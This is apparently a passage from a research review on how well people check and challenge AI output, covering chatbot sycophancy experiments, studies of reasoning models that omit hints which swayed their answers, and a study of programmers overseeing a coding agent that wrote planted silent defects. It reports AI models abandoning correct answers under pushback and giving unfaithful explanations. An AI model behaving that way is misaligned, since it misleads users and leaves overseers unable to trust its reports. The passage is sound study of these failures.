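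The reviewers reserve "reliance" for a user's willingness to hand control of a task to the machine, which only two of the 82 studies measured or discussed. Their distinction between persuasion and reliance is useful, but willingness to hand over control doesn't measure judgment either, because a doctor may be right to hand over a task that the machine does well.

### Objections that come from the user's prior beliefs

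The WildChat results suggest that many objections begin with what the user already believed, which isn't always a fault. If the chatbot had quoted a train fare double what Irene remembered paying, she would have been right to object at once. Somebody with a fixed dislike of trains might send the same message, but Peirce would say that this person, unlike Irene, was clinging to an opinion rather than using evidence.

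A user may object because of the evidence or because the AI system disagreed with them. One way to tell which is to ask whether they would still have objected if the evidence had been different. A log of one conversation can't show this. Huang proposes experiments that randomly vary whether the AI system agrees with people and whether it is correct, which would separate the two influences.

People's opinion of their own ability also matters. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made personal-finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them equally sound. Participants chose one, saw an AI recommendation with an explanation, and then confirmed or changed their choice. The researchers measured acceptance in the last two decisions, where the AI always recommended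 a sound option. If a participant had already picked one sound option, the AI recommended the other.

Among people who received advice on every decision, those who rated their own financial skill highest switched to the recommended option 38.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the others. Since the advice was always sound, the people who rejected it more often were not catching more mistakes in it. They were not necessarily making mistakes either, because many were keeping a choice that was just as good. In this experiment, rejecting the advice was a better indicator of how people rated their own skill than of how well they had examined the advice.

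For a second group, the AI withheld its advice on two earlier decisions, chosen at random. In this group, people with high opinions of their own skill accepted 53.3% of the later recommendations. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to relief from the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view. The group had also been told that the AI would speak only when it judged its input to be beneficial, which may have contributed. The rejection rate fell by 15 percentage points although the advice was no better. An indicator that treats rejection as independent thinking would therefore classify these users as more passive, when they may only have been less tired of being advised.

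A general dislike of AI could have the same effect, but there is little evidence on how large that effect is. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found only four healthcare studies that measured attitudes to AI. One tested whether these attitudes were linked to reliance, another tested whether they were linked to how far explanations swayed people, and neither found a link. The studies in the review averaged 34.5 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

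### When the AI system gives way

The AI system's response doesn't reliably show whether a challenge was justified. If Maya objects and the chatbot retracts its answer, she may have caught an error, but language models also retract correct answers when users object. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after widespread complaints that it agreed with users too readily.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) measured this tendency, known as sycophancy, in six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" and inviting them to reconsider changed 4% to 11% of their answers. Telling them they were wrong and asserting the opposite changed about 15% to 34%. On average, this contradiction turned a right answer into a wrong one in 19.4%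 of trials and a wrong answer into a right one in 6.1%. The reported fall in accuracy, 6.3 percentage points, is smaller than these figures imply, so the exact size of the harm is uncertain. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, which may change their answers less often when challenged.

Giving way to an objection isn't always harmful. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested small open models on multiple-choice questions and followed every answer with the same objection, which expressed doubt but gave no reason. Qwen3-4B first answered 660 of 1,000 questions correctly. When it could reason at length before replying, it abandoned about 90 of those right answers but corrected about 147 of its 340 wrong ones. When it had room for only a short reply, it corrected about 42, fewer than the number of right answers it abandoned.

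The net effect depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The objection helps if the model's initial accuracy, *a*, is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point is 76%. With the same *c* and *k*, a model that was right 90% of the time would lose about 8 percentage points of accuracy, because it would have many more right answers to abandon.

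Challenges that improve an answer are as much a problem for the indicator as those that make it worse. In Lee's experiment, the answers improved even though the objection was the same every time and the "user" had examined nothing. Sam could get the same improvement by typing that objection after every answer. A better answer after a challenge is therefore not evidence that the user found anything wrong with the original.

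*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of a user's objection from the effect of the answer the user proposes, using short factual questions and mostly small models. The models' answers moved towards whatever the user proposed, whether or not it was true. Objections without an alternative answer unsettled right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. Of 81 wrong answers that persisted when the question was asked again, repeating the question further corrected only two, while stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

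This seems to conflict with Lee's finding that many errors were corrected after an empty objection. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. A model can find a mistake by working through four options again, but more reasoning is less likely to recover a name or date it never learned.

If Tom wrongly insisted that driving was cheaper and the chatbot apologised and agreed, the log would show a challenge followed by a correction, just as it would for Maya's discovery. Users may also learn that objecting changes the chatbot's answer, so a system that readily agrees could lead users to challenge it more often without checking any more than before.

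### Explanations that discourage objections

An explanation can also stop people from objecting when they should. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues used language models to write explanations for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Automated ratings had given explanations of this kind high marks for plausibility, coherence and clarity, but the ones in this study did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks that tested their usefulness.

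In one task, readers estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some read an explanation written for a different week.

| What the reader saw | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Data and the right explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Data and an explanation of another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The right explanation raised confidence slightly but reliably. The wrong one raised it by nearly as much, though that increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The presence of an explanation seems to have mattered more than its content.

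In another task, researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts and asked readers to identify the unreliable ones. Without explanations, readers flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts and 5% of the sound ones, so discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was 0.25. With explanations, which made even the corrupted data sound plausible, they flagged 15% and under 2%, and discrimination fell to about 0.13.

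The "readers" in all five tasks were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the study can't show how people would respond. But He and colleagues found a similar effect in their loan experiment, where people gave up correct answers more often when they had explanations. If a company added explanations and then saw fewer challenges, it would need to find out whether its system had improved or its users had become easier to reassure.

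### Objecting to reasons that the AI system did not use

Even when a user's objection to an explanation is sound, the reasons it challenges may have had little to do with the AI system's answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and selecting the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. They then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a user could spend more time studying an explanation that omits something that influenced the answer.

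*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 53.9% for hints that encouraged a model to agree with a suggested answer. A keyword search found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers, which are often all that a user reads.

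Suppose Tom had said at the start that he hoped to take the train, and this had changed the chatbot's recommendation. The explanation might still have given only distances and prices. Maya could have checked every figure without discovering that Tom's remark had changed the recommendation.

Her checking would still have been useful. She wanted to know whether the train was cheaper, and leaving out the return journey makes the sum wrong however the chatbot arrived at its advice. For that purpose, an explanation only has to contain claims she can test. But someone whose job is to supervise the AI system has to find out whether it is swayed by things that should not affect it. That person could challenge every faulty reason in the explanation, earn a high score for discrimination, and still not know why the system gave the answers it did.

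## Checking activity compared with errors caught: a study of programmers and a coding agent

Besides objecting in a chat, a programmer can check an AI system's work by running the code, rereading the requirements, or trying an example that might break it. Software can record most of these checks. If experimenters plant a defect in the code, they can compare the checks people made with whether they found the defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 36 programmers and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own. The participants were checking code rather than an explanation, but the researchers faced the same problem of inferring thought from activity.

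### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

Each participant completed six short Python tasks, such as totalling the charges and refunds on members' accounts. The agent wrote the code directly into the file. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples, question the agent or reopen the task description. Before handing in a task, they had to run and pass a set of automatic checks. The researchers told them these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

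The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task. In another, it had a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining task, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The order varied between participants. Before starting the second round, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

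In the silently defective version of the accounts task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The researchers logged messages, edits, program runs, keystrokes and cursor movements. Smart glasses tracked participants' gaze, and a watch recorded their heart activity and breathing. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

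### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues divide oversight into three parts. Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked, taken from the ratings. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as running a test or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect.

Interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI had suggested that more checking activity might not mean more errors caught. One interviewee said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the follow-ups were mostly "yes", "no" or requests to fix something that hadn't worked. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Some people deliberately left low-priority work unchecked, while others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. One of them realised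 this after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

The researchers describe effective oversight as recognising when closer evaluation is needed and returning to the task at the right moment. That is close to regulating inquiry, but their measure is simpler. Someone who examined every line in all six tasks would get a perfect score, even though two contained no defect. A participant who missed a defect may also have had a reason for checking lightly. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious.

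### From checking to fixing

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result (39%). To find out what went wrong in the other 43, Dissanayake and colleagues used the messages, test code and logs to work out how far each participant had got.

| Stage reached | Cases | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
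| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, apparently by reading and editing the code.

The largest drop-off was between doing some checking and doing relevant checking. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One participant ran the available tests and, when they passed, assumed the solution was correct. Another copied the instructions into the chat and asked the agent to handle edge cases, leaving it to work out what they were.

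Participants could run a relevant check and still miss the defect. In five cases, they investigated a sensible risk unrelated to the defect. Testing the accounts code on cancelled charges would be an example. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. By contrast, a participant whose task involved merging tags regardless of capital letters noticed that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior", wrote a test for it, and saw the code fail.

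These counts give a likelihood ratio for each sign of checking, which is the share of fixed cases that showed the sign divided by the share of unfixed cases that did.

| Sign | Among 28 fixed | Among 43 not fixed | Likelihood ratio | Fixed when the sign was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any extra check | 28 | 37 | 1.16 | 43% |
| A relevant check | 26 | 14 | 2.85 | 65% |
| Revealing evidence | 26 | 9 | 4.44 | 74% |

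Participants fixed 39% of the defects overall, only 43% when they did some extra checking, and 65% when they did a relevant check. The absence of a relevant check is even more informative, since participants fixed only two of the 31 defects for which they didn't do one. Both of those repairs seem to have come from reading the code, which is surely a relevant way to check it. Counting that reading as a relevant check would raise the second and third ratios to 3.1 and 4.8.

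The ratios are rough. Almost every participant contributed two cases, so the 71 cases are not independent. An easy defect is also more likely both to be revealed by a test and to be fixed. The higher ratios are partly to be expected, because it is hard to fix a defect without first producing or noticing some evidence of it. The ratios concern whether the defect was fixed, so they do not directly measure how well participants regulated their effort.

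The better signs are also much harder to collect. Any log can show that a user ran code, but someone has to compare a test with the requirements to decide whether it was relevant, and has to know the defect to decide whether the test's output was revealing. People rarely know the defect outside an experiment. Even with that knowledge, classifying the activity took judgment, and two researchers coding the same sample agreed on 75% of it.

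Between the rounds, success nearly doubled, from 10 of 36 cases to 18 of 35, while the share of cases with any extra check stayed at about 92%. An indicator that recorded only whether participants checked would have shown no change. The share of cases with a relevant check rose from 50% to 63%, and the share with revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, but neither increase was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between tasks. Participants also became better at interpreting what they found. When they had revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

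Practice may explain some of this improvement, but participants had also learned that the agent could be wrong in ways the checks missed. One participant, who had expected to do well on all three tasks, failed one and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". People using a coding agent at work rarely get such prompt and accurate feedback.

Success also rose with programming skill, from 17% among the six beginners to 39% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Designing a test that could expose errors in the code seems to depend on understanding the code, and people don't necessarily gain that understanding by delegating more of the coding.

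### Confidence, pauses and bodily signals

Several measures that require no knowledge of the defect were also available, and some of them differed clearly between successes and failures.

| Average in silent-defect cases | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 min | 5.8 min |
| Share of time without typing | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
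| Confidence in first round (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in second round (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Participants' confidence was nearly useless as a guide to whether they had failed. They rated it at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Seeing their first-round results did not make their confidence in the second round a significantly better guide.

Other studies of people checking AI output have found the same problem. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are short statements in code about what a function should do. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Written explanations did not help overall. Inaccurate or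 incomplete explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, yet programmers who read these flawed explanations were more confident than those who read none.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface meant to help people find errors in a web-browsing agent's work. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the relevant steps. The 12 participants' accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose, most of all when they had accepted a wrong answer (from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale).

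Self-rated thoroughness was more useful in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, but only for comparing a person with themselves. When participants spent longer on a task than they usually did, or ran more of their own tests, they tended to rate themselves higher. But participants who generally gave high ratings did not reliably spend longer or test more than those who gave low ones. People use such scales differently, so one programmer might rate ten minutes of testing a 3 while another rates two minutes a 5.

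Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Ten rated themselves higher on that task, four gave both tasks the same rating, and one rated themselves lower. But they made these ratings after finishing, and finding a defect is a good reason to believe one has been thorough, so the difference may partly reflect success rather than the checking that led to it.

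Participants spent a much larger share of the task without pressing a key when they fixed the defect than when they did not. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not distinguish the two outcomes. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that during these pauses, participants were reading the code, revisiting the requirements or thinking about edge cases. Some may just have been waiting for the agent to finish another attempt. Still, an indicator that treats constant input as engagement would probably have ranked the successful tasks below the unsuccessful ones.

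The gaze measures gave contradictory results. Across all the silent-defect cases, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute (a lower fixation rate) when they fixed the defect. But the 16 participants with one success and one failure averaged 7.4 more fixations per minute when they succeeded. The overall pattern may have arisen because people who tended to succeed also tended to have lower fixation rates, not because people's rates fall when they check well. In a model that adjusted for time and task order, the link between fixation rate and success was too uncertain to rely on.

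Heart activity and breathing did not differ by kind of code or by outcome. Arousal fell gradually over the session, probably because participants were getting used to the laboratory. Averaging over a whole task could have hidden a brief response when someone noticed a problem, so these results don't rule out a more precise measure. However, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* that skin conductance, a common measure of arousal, correlated with programmers' performance when they worked without AI but not when they had its help. A signal that researchers have validated in ordinary programming may therefore need testing again when an AI system does part of the work.

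### Did time lead to detection, or did detection take time?

Participants spent nearly twice as long on the silent defects they fixed as on those they did not fix, which makes time the most tempting choice for a simple indicator. The association remained strong when the researchers allowed for the round, task order and repeated measurements of the same people.

But the recorded time also included what participants did after finding the defect. They had to correct the code or get the agent to correct it, run it again, and pass the automatic checks, so these steps must account for part of the five-minute difference. Two participants could have checked for equally long, and the one who noticed the error would still have a longer recorded time because they stayed to repair it.

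In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, people only had to say whether the agent's answer was right, so their times did not include fixing errors. With the ordinary interface, they took 271 seconds on average when they caught an error and 252 when they missed one. With the new interface, the averages were 230 and 234 seconds. People who caught an error therefore took about as long as those who missed it, although the sample was small and a five-minute guideline probably made the times more alike.

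Experiments that control how much time people have give better evidence about cause. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, a 2019 review, covers two such experiments, which reduced the time people had to look for defects. In manual software testing, people under time pressure found significantly fewer defects, so having enough time helps. They also found more per minute, which suggests that the later minutes were less productive. When people checked written requirements, the drop in defects found was too small to distinguish from chance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reported that forcing a ten-second pause when people's trust in an AI system was high reduced overreliance.

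Extra time that people choose to spend is harder to interpret, because whatever made them slow down may also affect their judgment. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes deliberated longer but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues asked 32 software practitioners to review code written entirely by people, with some passages falsely labelled as written by a language model. The label made reviewers look at a passage for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but did not change the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of how closely people were reading. The study did not measure how many faults reviewers found, so it can't show whether the extra time was useful.

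The six programming tasks also show why one time limit would not work for every task. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases, the best result of any task, and spent an average of 6.1 minutes on it, less than on any other. In the hardest task, the code wrongly merged gym-style classes that ran back to back, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only one of 12 participants fixed this, though they spent 8.7 minutes on average. A company that flagged quick reviews as careless would have flagged the task on which people did best. A useful comparison has to be between people doing the same task, and has to separate checking from repair.

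This range, from 8% to 75%, also limits what readers can conclude from the overall success rate of 39%. The same participants might have looked vigilant or careless if the study had used six other defects.

### Scrutiny after a visible failure

A person who regulates their inquiry well should check harder when they have reason to doubt the system, such as after a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues expected such a failure to make participants more careful in the next task, but overall it did not. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

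The result looked different when the researchers separated cases by what came between the visible failure and the silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it immediately followed the failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. Seeing the agent write correct code once may have been enough to restore their trust.

This is weak evidence for such a quick decline. The 11 cases came from six people, and the groups did not all face the same defects, although the difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. A 40% success rate after a visible failure implies 14 fixed defects, but the two groups contain only 13. If the missing one belonged to the smaller group, that group's success rate would double to 18%.

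If the effect is real, the timing of a user's checks could mislead an observer. A burst of testing after a failed check shows that the user responded to a warning from the software, but not that they would have looked for a problem without one, as they would need to do to catch a silent defect. Relaxing after a success isn't always a mistake, though. If most of an agent's work is correct, a user who stayed as suspicious as they were just after a failure would waste a lot of time.

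### Accepting and rejecting code suggestions

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested simpler traces against planted errors. They built a tool that suggests one line of code at a time, which a programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Fifty-five students in an introductory course used it for up to an hour on a standard exercise, without knowing that errors had been planted. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong for what the student was doing, such as subtracting one from a counter that needed to go up. The researchers counted accepting one of these suggestions as failing an "attention check".

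Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with Tab also tended to fail more of these checks (ρ = 0.73). This correlation overstates how good an indicator the acceptance rate is, because the two measures overlap. A student who accepts nearly everything will accept nearly all the planted errors, so the correlation would be high even if no student could tell a good suggestion from a bad one. To measure whether students could tell them apart, the researchers would have to compare each student's acceptance rate for planted errors with their rate for ordinary suggestions.

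Time was a weaker indicator. The tool measured how long a suggestion was on screen before the student did anything, so the measure did not include repairs, unlike the task times in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Students who waited longer failed somewhat fewer checks (ρ = −0.26), but in a group of 55 this correlation falls just short of statistical significance. They also did slightly worse on the exercise (ρ = −0.17), although Hutchison and colleagues later say that longer times went with slightly better performance. A correlation that small, in either direction, could easily be due to chance.

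Failing the attention checks was only weakly related to how many of the exercise's tests a student's final program passed (ρ = −0.17). One reason may be that students had another way to catch mistakes. Those who acted on suggestions quickly also tended to run their code more often, and Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some accepted lines with little thought and relied on running the code to verify them. This can be sensible for a single line in a small program, since running the program takes seconds and may reveal more than inspecting the line. A measure that stops when the student presses Tab would miss this check.

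Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical engagement. Their data support this, and also give reason to question using acceptance of a planted error as the standard of comparison. Acceptance shows that a student did not reject the error at that moment, but the student may still have found it a minute later.

### Fewer prompts in a spreadsheet study

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that pauses after each important step in a spreadsheet, explains what it did and shows the formula. Users can then question the step, edit it or try an alternative. Sixteen people each did one financial task with this agent and one with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them afterwards. With the agent that paused, people sent fewer messages and explained its work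 better.

| Average per person | Step-by-step agent | All-at-once agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

People also sent fewer prompts to the step-by-step agent, about two or three instead of four (the paper gives both 2.19 and 3.18). They needed fewer words because they could point to the step they wanted to change instead of describing the whole task again. The number and length of their messages would make them look less engaged, but they described more of the agent's steps, formulas and reasons when asked what it had done and why.

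People's better explanations may overstate what they understood, because the agent had just shown them a description of every formula and they could repeat it. The study is also less useful than the programming experiment for measuring how well people catch errors. The mistakes were not planted, so their number could differ between sessions, and the count of detected problems includes some that the software pointed out. People completed about as much of the task correctly with either agent.

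One participant trusted the step-by-step agent more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Checking less was reasonable if the visible steps gave the participant good evidence that the work was right, but not if the steps merely looked orderly. The log would show the same reduction in checking in both cases.

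## Analysing what users say, and combining several measures

A log can show that a user has started checking less, but not whether they had a good reason. The user's messages sometimes reveal the reason, so some researchers use discourse analysis. They sort messages by the kind of thinking each seems to express, or count words that people tend to use when reasoning.

### Coding a conversation for depth

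Many of these researchers use ICAP, a scheme that Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie set out in 2014 for classroom learning. It has four levels, from highest to lowest: interactive, constructive, active and passive. The theory predicts that people learn more at each higher level. When researchers apply ICAP to chatbots, they judge only what the user contributes, because a language model can write an impressive reply to a question that took little thought.

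| Level | What the user contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A general request or an acknowledgement | "Which one should I take?" |
| Active | Specific content without reasoning | "What fuel price did you use?" |
| Constructive | Reasoning that the AI did not supply | "The fuel should cost double, because I have to drive home too." |
| Interactive | Reasoning that builds on the AI's replies over several turns | "With the fuel doubled, driving is only cheaper if three of us share the car." |

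The boundaries between levels differ between coding schemes. Maya asked whether the fuel cost covered the drive home too. *From Dialogue to Task* (Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues, 2026) would label this active, because she asked a specific question without giving her own reasoning. *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations* (Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) counts targeted questions as constructive. It also reserves the interactive level for learners who build knowledge together as peers, so nobody can reach it with an AI tutor. *From Dialogue to Task* does use that level for conversations with AI, and counts applying the AI's suggestions as one sign of it. Under this scheme, a student who kept making the changes an AI system proposed could rank above one who found a mistake alone.

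Depth also differs from correctness, since people can reason at length and still be wrong. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) therefore codes the quality and correctness of the reasoning separately from the ICAP level.

To find out whether a scheme is clear enough to use, coders label the same conversations independently and compare results. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when a label is rare. If two coders each call 12% of conversations constructive, choosing at random, they will still agree about 79% of the time, mostly because both say no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

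κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, coders who agreed 90% of the time would have a kappa of only about 0.5.

Zhuang and colleagues had two researchers and a language model, GPT-5.5, label 200 conversations, and they revised the instructions until every pair of coders reached a kappa of at least 0.60 on every label. Across the labels, kappa ranged from 0.83 to 0.96 between the two researchers and from 0.62 to 0.85 between the researchers and the model. One researcher later labelled 200 new conversations without seeing the model's answers, and agreement held up. People and the model could therefore apply the rules fairly consistently, but they could still be wrong about what a user was thinking.

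### What the labels predicted

The conversations came from 1,681 students in 40 university courses. The students used an online platform to write practice questions, review classmates' questions and answer them, with a different AI companion for each activity. The researchers labelled 2,723 conversations but set aside 1,894 in which the student had only clicked ready-made messages. The remaining 829 divided as follows:

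| Level | All | Writing questions | Reviewing classmates' work | Practising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 37.4% | 26.0% | 59.0% | 33.3% |
| Active | 27.1% | 26.2% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| Constructive | 14.0% | 19.3% | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| Interactive | 13.3% | 21.6% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Off-task | 8.2% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 15.1% |

The rules classify conversations of ready-made messages as passive. Including those conversations would raise the passive share to 81% and leave 8% in the top two levels combined.

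The activity made a large difference. A student writing a question has a draft to explain and defend, while someone practising on questions with one right answer mostly needs to know whether they got it right. The same student could therefore seem to think deeply in one activity and shallowly in another, even if they regulated their inquiry equally well in both.

When students were writing questions, constructive conversations were 14 percentage points less likely than average to be the last thing they did in a session, and interactive conversations were 17 points less likely. But students who had these conversations did not go back and forth between the AI and their work clearly more often than students whose conversations were passive or active (2.18 compared with 2.05 returns per question). Classmates rated the first group's finished questions slightly higher, at 4.33 out of 5 compared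 with 4.08, though with only 98 questions, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.47. The number of returns had no clear relationship with the ratings, so counting returns would not have revealed the difference in quality.

The labels also did not show that, among students whose conversations were passive, those who typed at least one message returned to their work more often than those who only clicked.

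Zhuang and colleagues adjusted for each student's earlier ratings, but a student who understood a particular topic well would probably both reason more in the chat and write a better question. The ratings also reflect work done with AI help, and don't measure what the students could do alone or whether they noticed any AI mistakes.

Results from the practice activity were also hard to interpret. After a wrong answer, students who consulted the AI within 30 seconds were less likely to try again, but those who did try again were more likely to be right. The students who stopped may have understood their mistake or given up.

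Weatherholtz and colleagues at the education charity Khan Academy labelled far more conversations and compared each student's results across their own conversations. They used GPT-4o to classify about 200,000 maths conversations between school students and the charity's AI tutor. It labelled 72.2% passive, 21.6% active and 0.7% constructive. Students were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to get the next question on the same skill right after an active conversation than after a passive one, and about 10 points more likely after a constructive one. The difference between active and constructive conversations was not statistically significant.

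Comparing students with themselves rules out the explanation that able students both talk more deeply and answer better. But the same student may be more alert on some days, which could improve both the conversation and the next answer. Students also used the tutor again on about 60% of the next questions, so the result is not a test of unaided learning.

The constructive label is also rare in the full collection, so good agreement with an expert on a sample rich in constructive conversations is weak evidence that the label is reliable there. Weatherholtz and colleagues compared the model with an expert on 344 conversations, about a fifth of them constructive, and the model wrongly applied the label to roughly 2% of the others. At that rate, mistakes alone would produce three times as many constructive labels as the model assigned in the full collection. The model must have made this mistake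 less often there, but mistakes could still account for many of the labels.

### Coding for regulation

Some researchers look for regulation itself. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Regulating the AI Tutor*, classify messages by whether the student is planning, monitoring their own understanding, requesting help or evaluating the AI's reply. They also record whether the student catches the AI's mistakes. They applied the scheme to 98 German students aged 14 and 15 who used an AI tutor to prepare for a maths exam.

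On average, 72.9% of a student's messages were requests, 18.1% were planning, 5.7% were monitoring and 3.4% were evaluation. At least half of the students wrote no monitoring messages, and at least half wrote no evaluation messages. Before the session, about 70% said they wanted the AI to check their understanding, but on average only 16% of a student's requests were for it to verify something. A language model assigned these labels, and Abdelghani and colleagues describe them as provisional until people have checked them.

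Even correct labels cover only the regulation that students put into words. A student who reads a reply, decides that she understands it and moves on has monitored her understanding without typing anything. People don't normally tell a chatbot that they have followed its explanation, so the lack of such messages is weak evidence that they weren't monitoring.

Messages can also look like regulation when they are not. *Discovering Self-Regulated Learning Patterns in Chatbot-Powered Education Environment* uses a dictionary that matches prompts to regulatory actions, one of which is improving a prompt to get better feedback. The participant in the CausaDisco research who kept changing prompts until ChatGPT gave the expected answer might well have been counted as regulating.

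### Counting words, and what mediation can show

A less laborious method is to count words with software. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people discussed political issues, such as crime and unemployment, with a chatbot. Participants answered questions about their knowledge of the issue, and their confidence in that knowledge, before and after each conversation.

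The researchers used LIWC, a program with lists of words associated with different kinds of thinking. They chose six categories: insight (such as "realize" and "think"), cause, discrepancy, tentativeness, certainty and differentiation. A factor analysis, which looks for a common pattern behind several measures, suggested that the six reflected one underlying quality, so the researchers combined them into a score for "cognitive engagement".

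Software calculates such a score the same way every time, but words are a crude measure of thought. "I think so, thanks" contains an insight word but shows little reasoning, while "You left out the drive home" points out an omission without using any obvious reasoning word. People wrote only about five messages per conversation, so a few words could change their score. The chatbot was also instructed to ask open-ended questions, and Borah and colleagues found that people use more reasoning words after such questions.

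Furniturewala and colleagues then used mediation analysis to ask whether engagement explained the relationship between the chatbot's explanations and what people learned. The method estimates two links:

- *a*: how much engagement changes as the share of explanation in the chatbot's replies increases
- *b*: how much knowledge gain changes with engagement, when the share of explanation stays the same

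The indirect effect, which runs through engagement, is *a* × *b*. Any remaining relationship between explanation and knowledge is the direct effect. A model without a direct effect fitted about as well as one with it (p = 0.52). The researchers concluded that explanatory richness affected knowledge entirely through engagement, but this result does not rule out a direct effect.

The indirect effect was also negative (z = −2.25), so one link was positive and the other negative. Either more explanation went with less engagement, or people with higher engagement scores gained less knowledge. Neither possibility fits the paper's conclusion that explanations help people learn by sustaining their engagement. The overall relationship between explanation and knowledge was not statistically significant, although people became more confident when the chatbot explained more.

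Mediation analysis doesn't show cause by itself, and Furniturewala and colleagues describe their results as associations. They didn't control how much the chatbot explained or how engaged people were. People confused by an issue might prompt longer explanations, use more tentative words and learn less, which would produce a negative indirect effect even if neither the explanations nor the engagement harmed learning.

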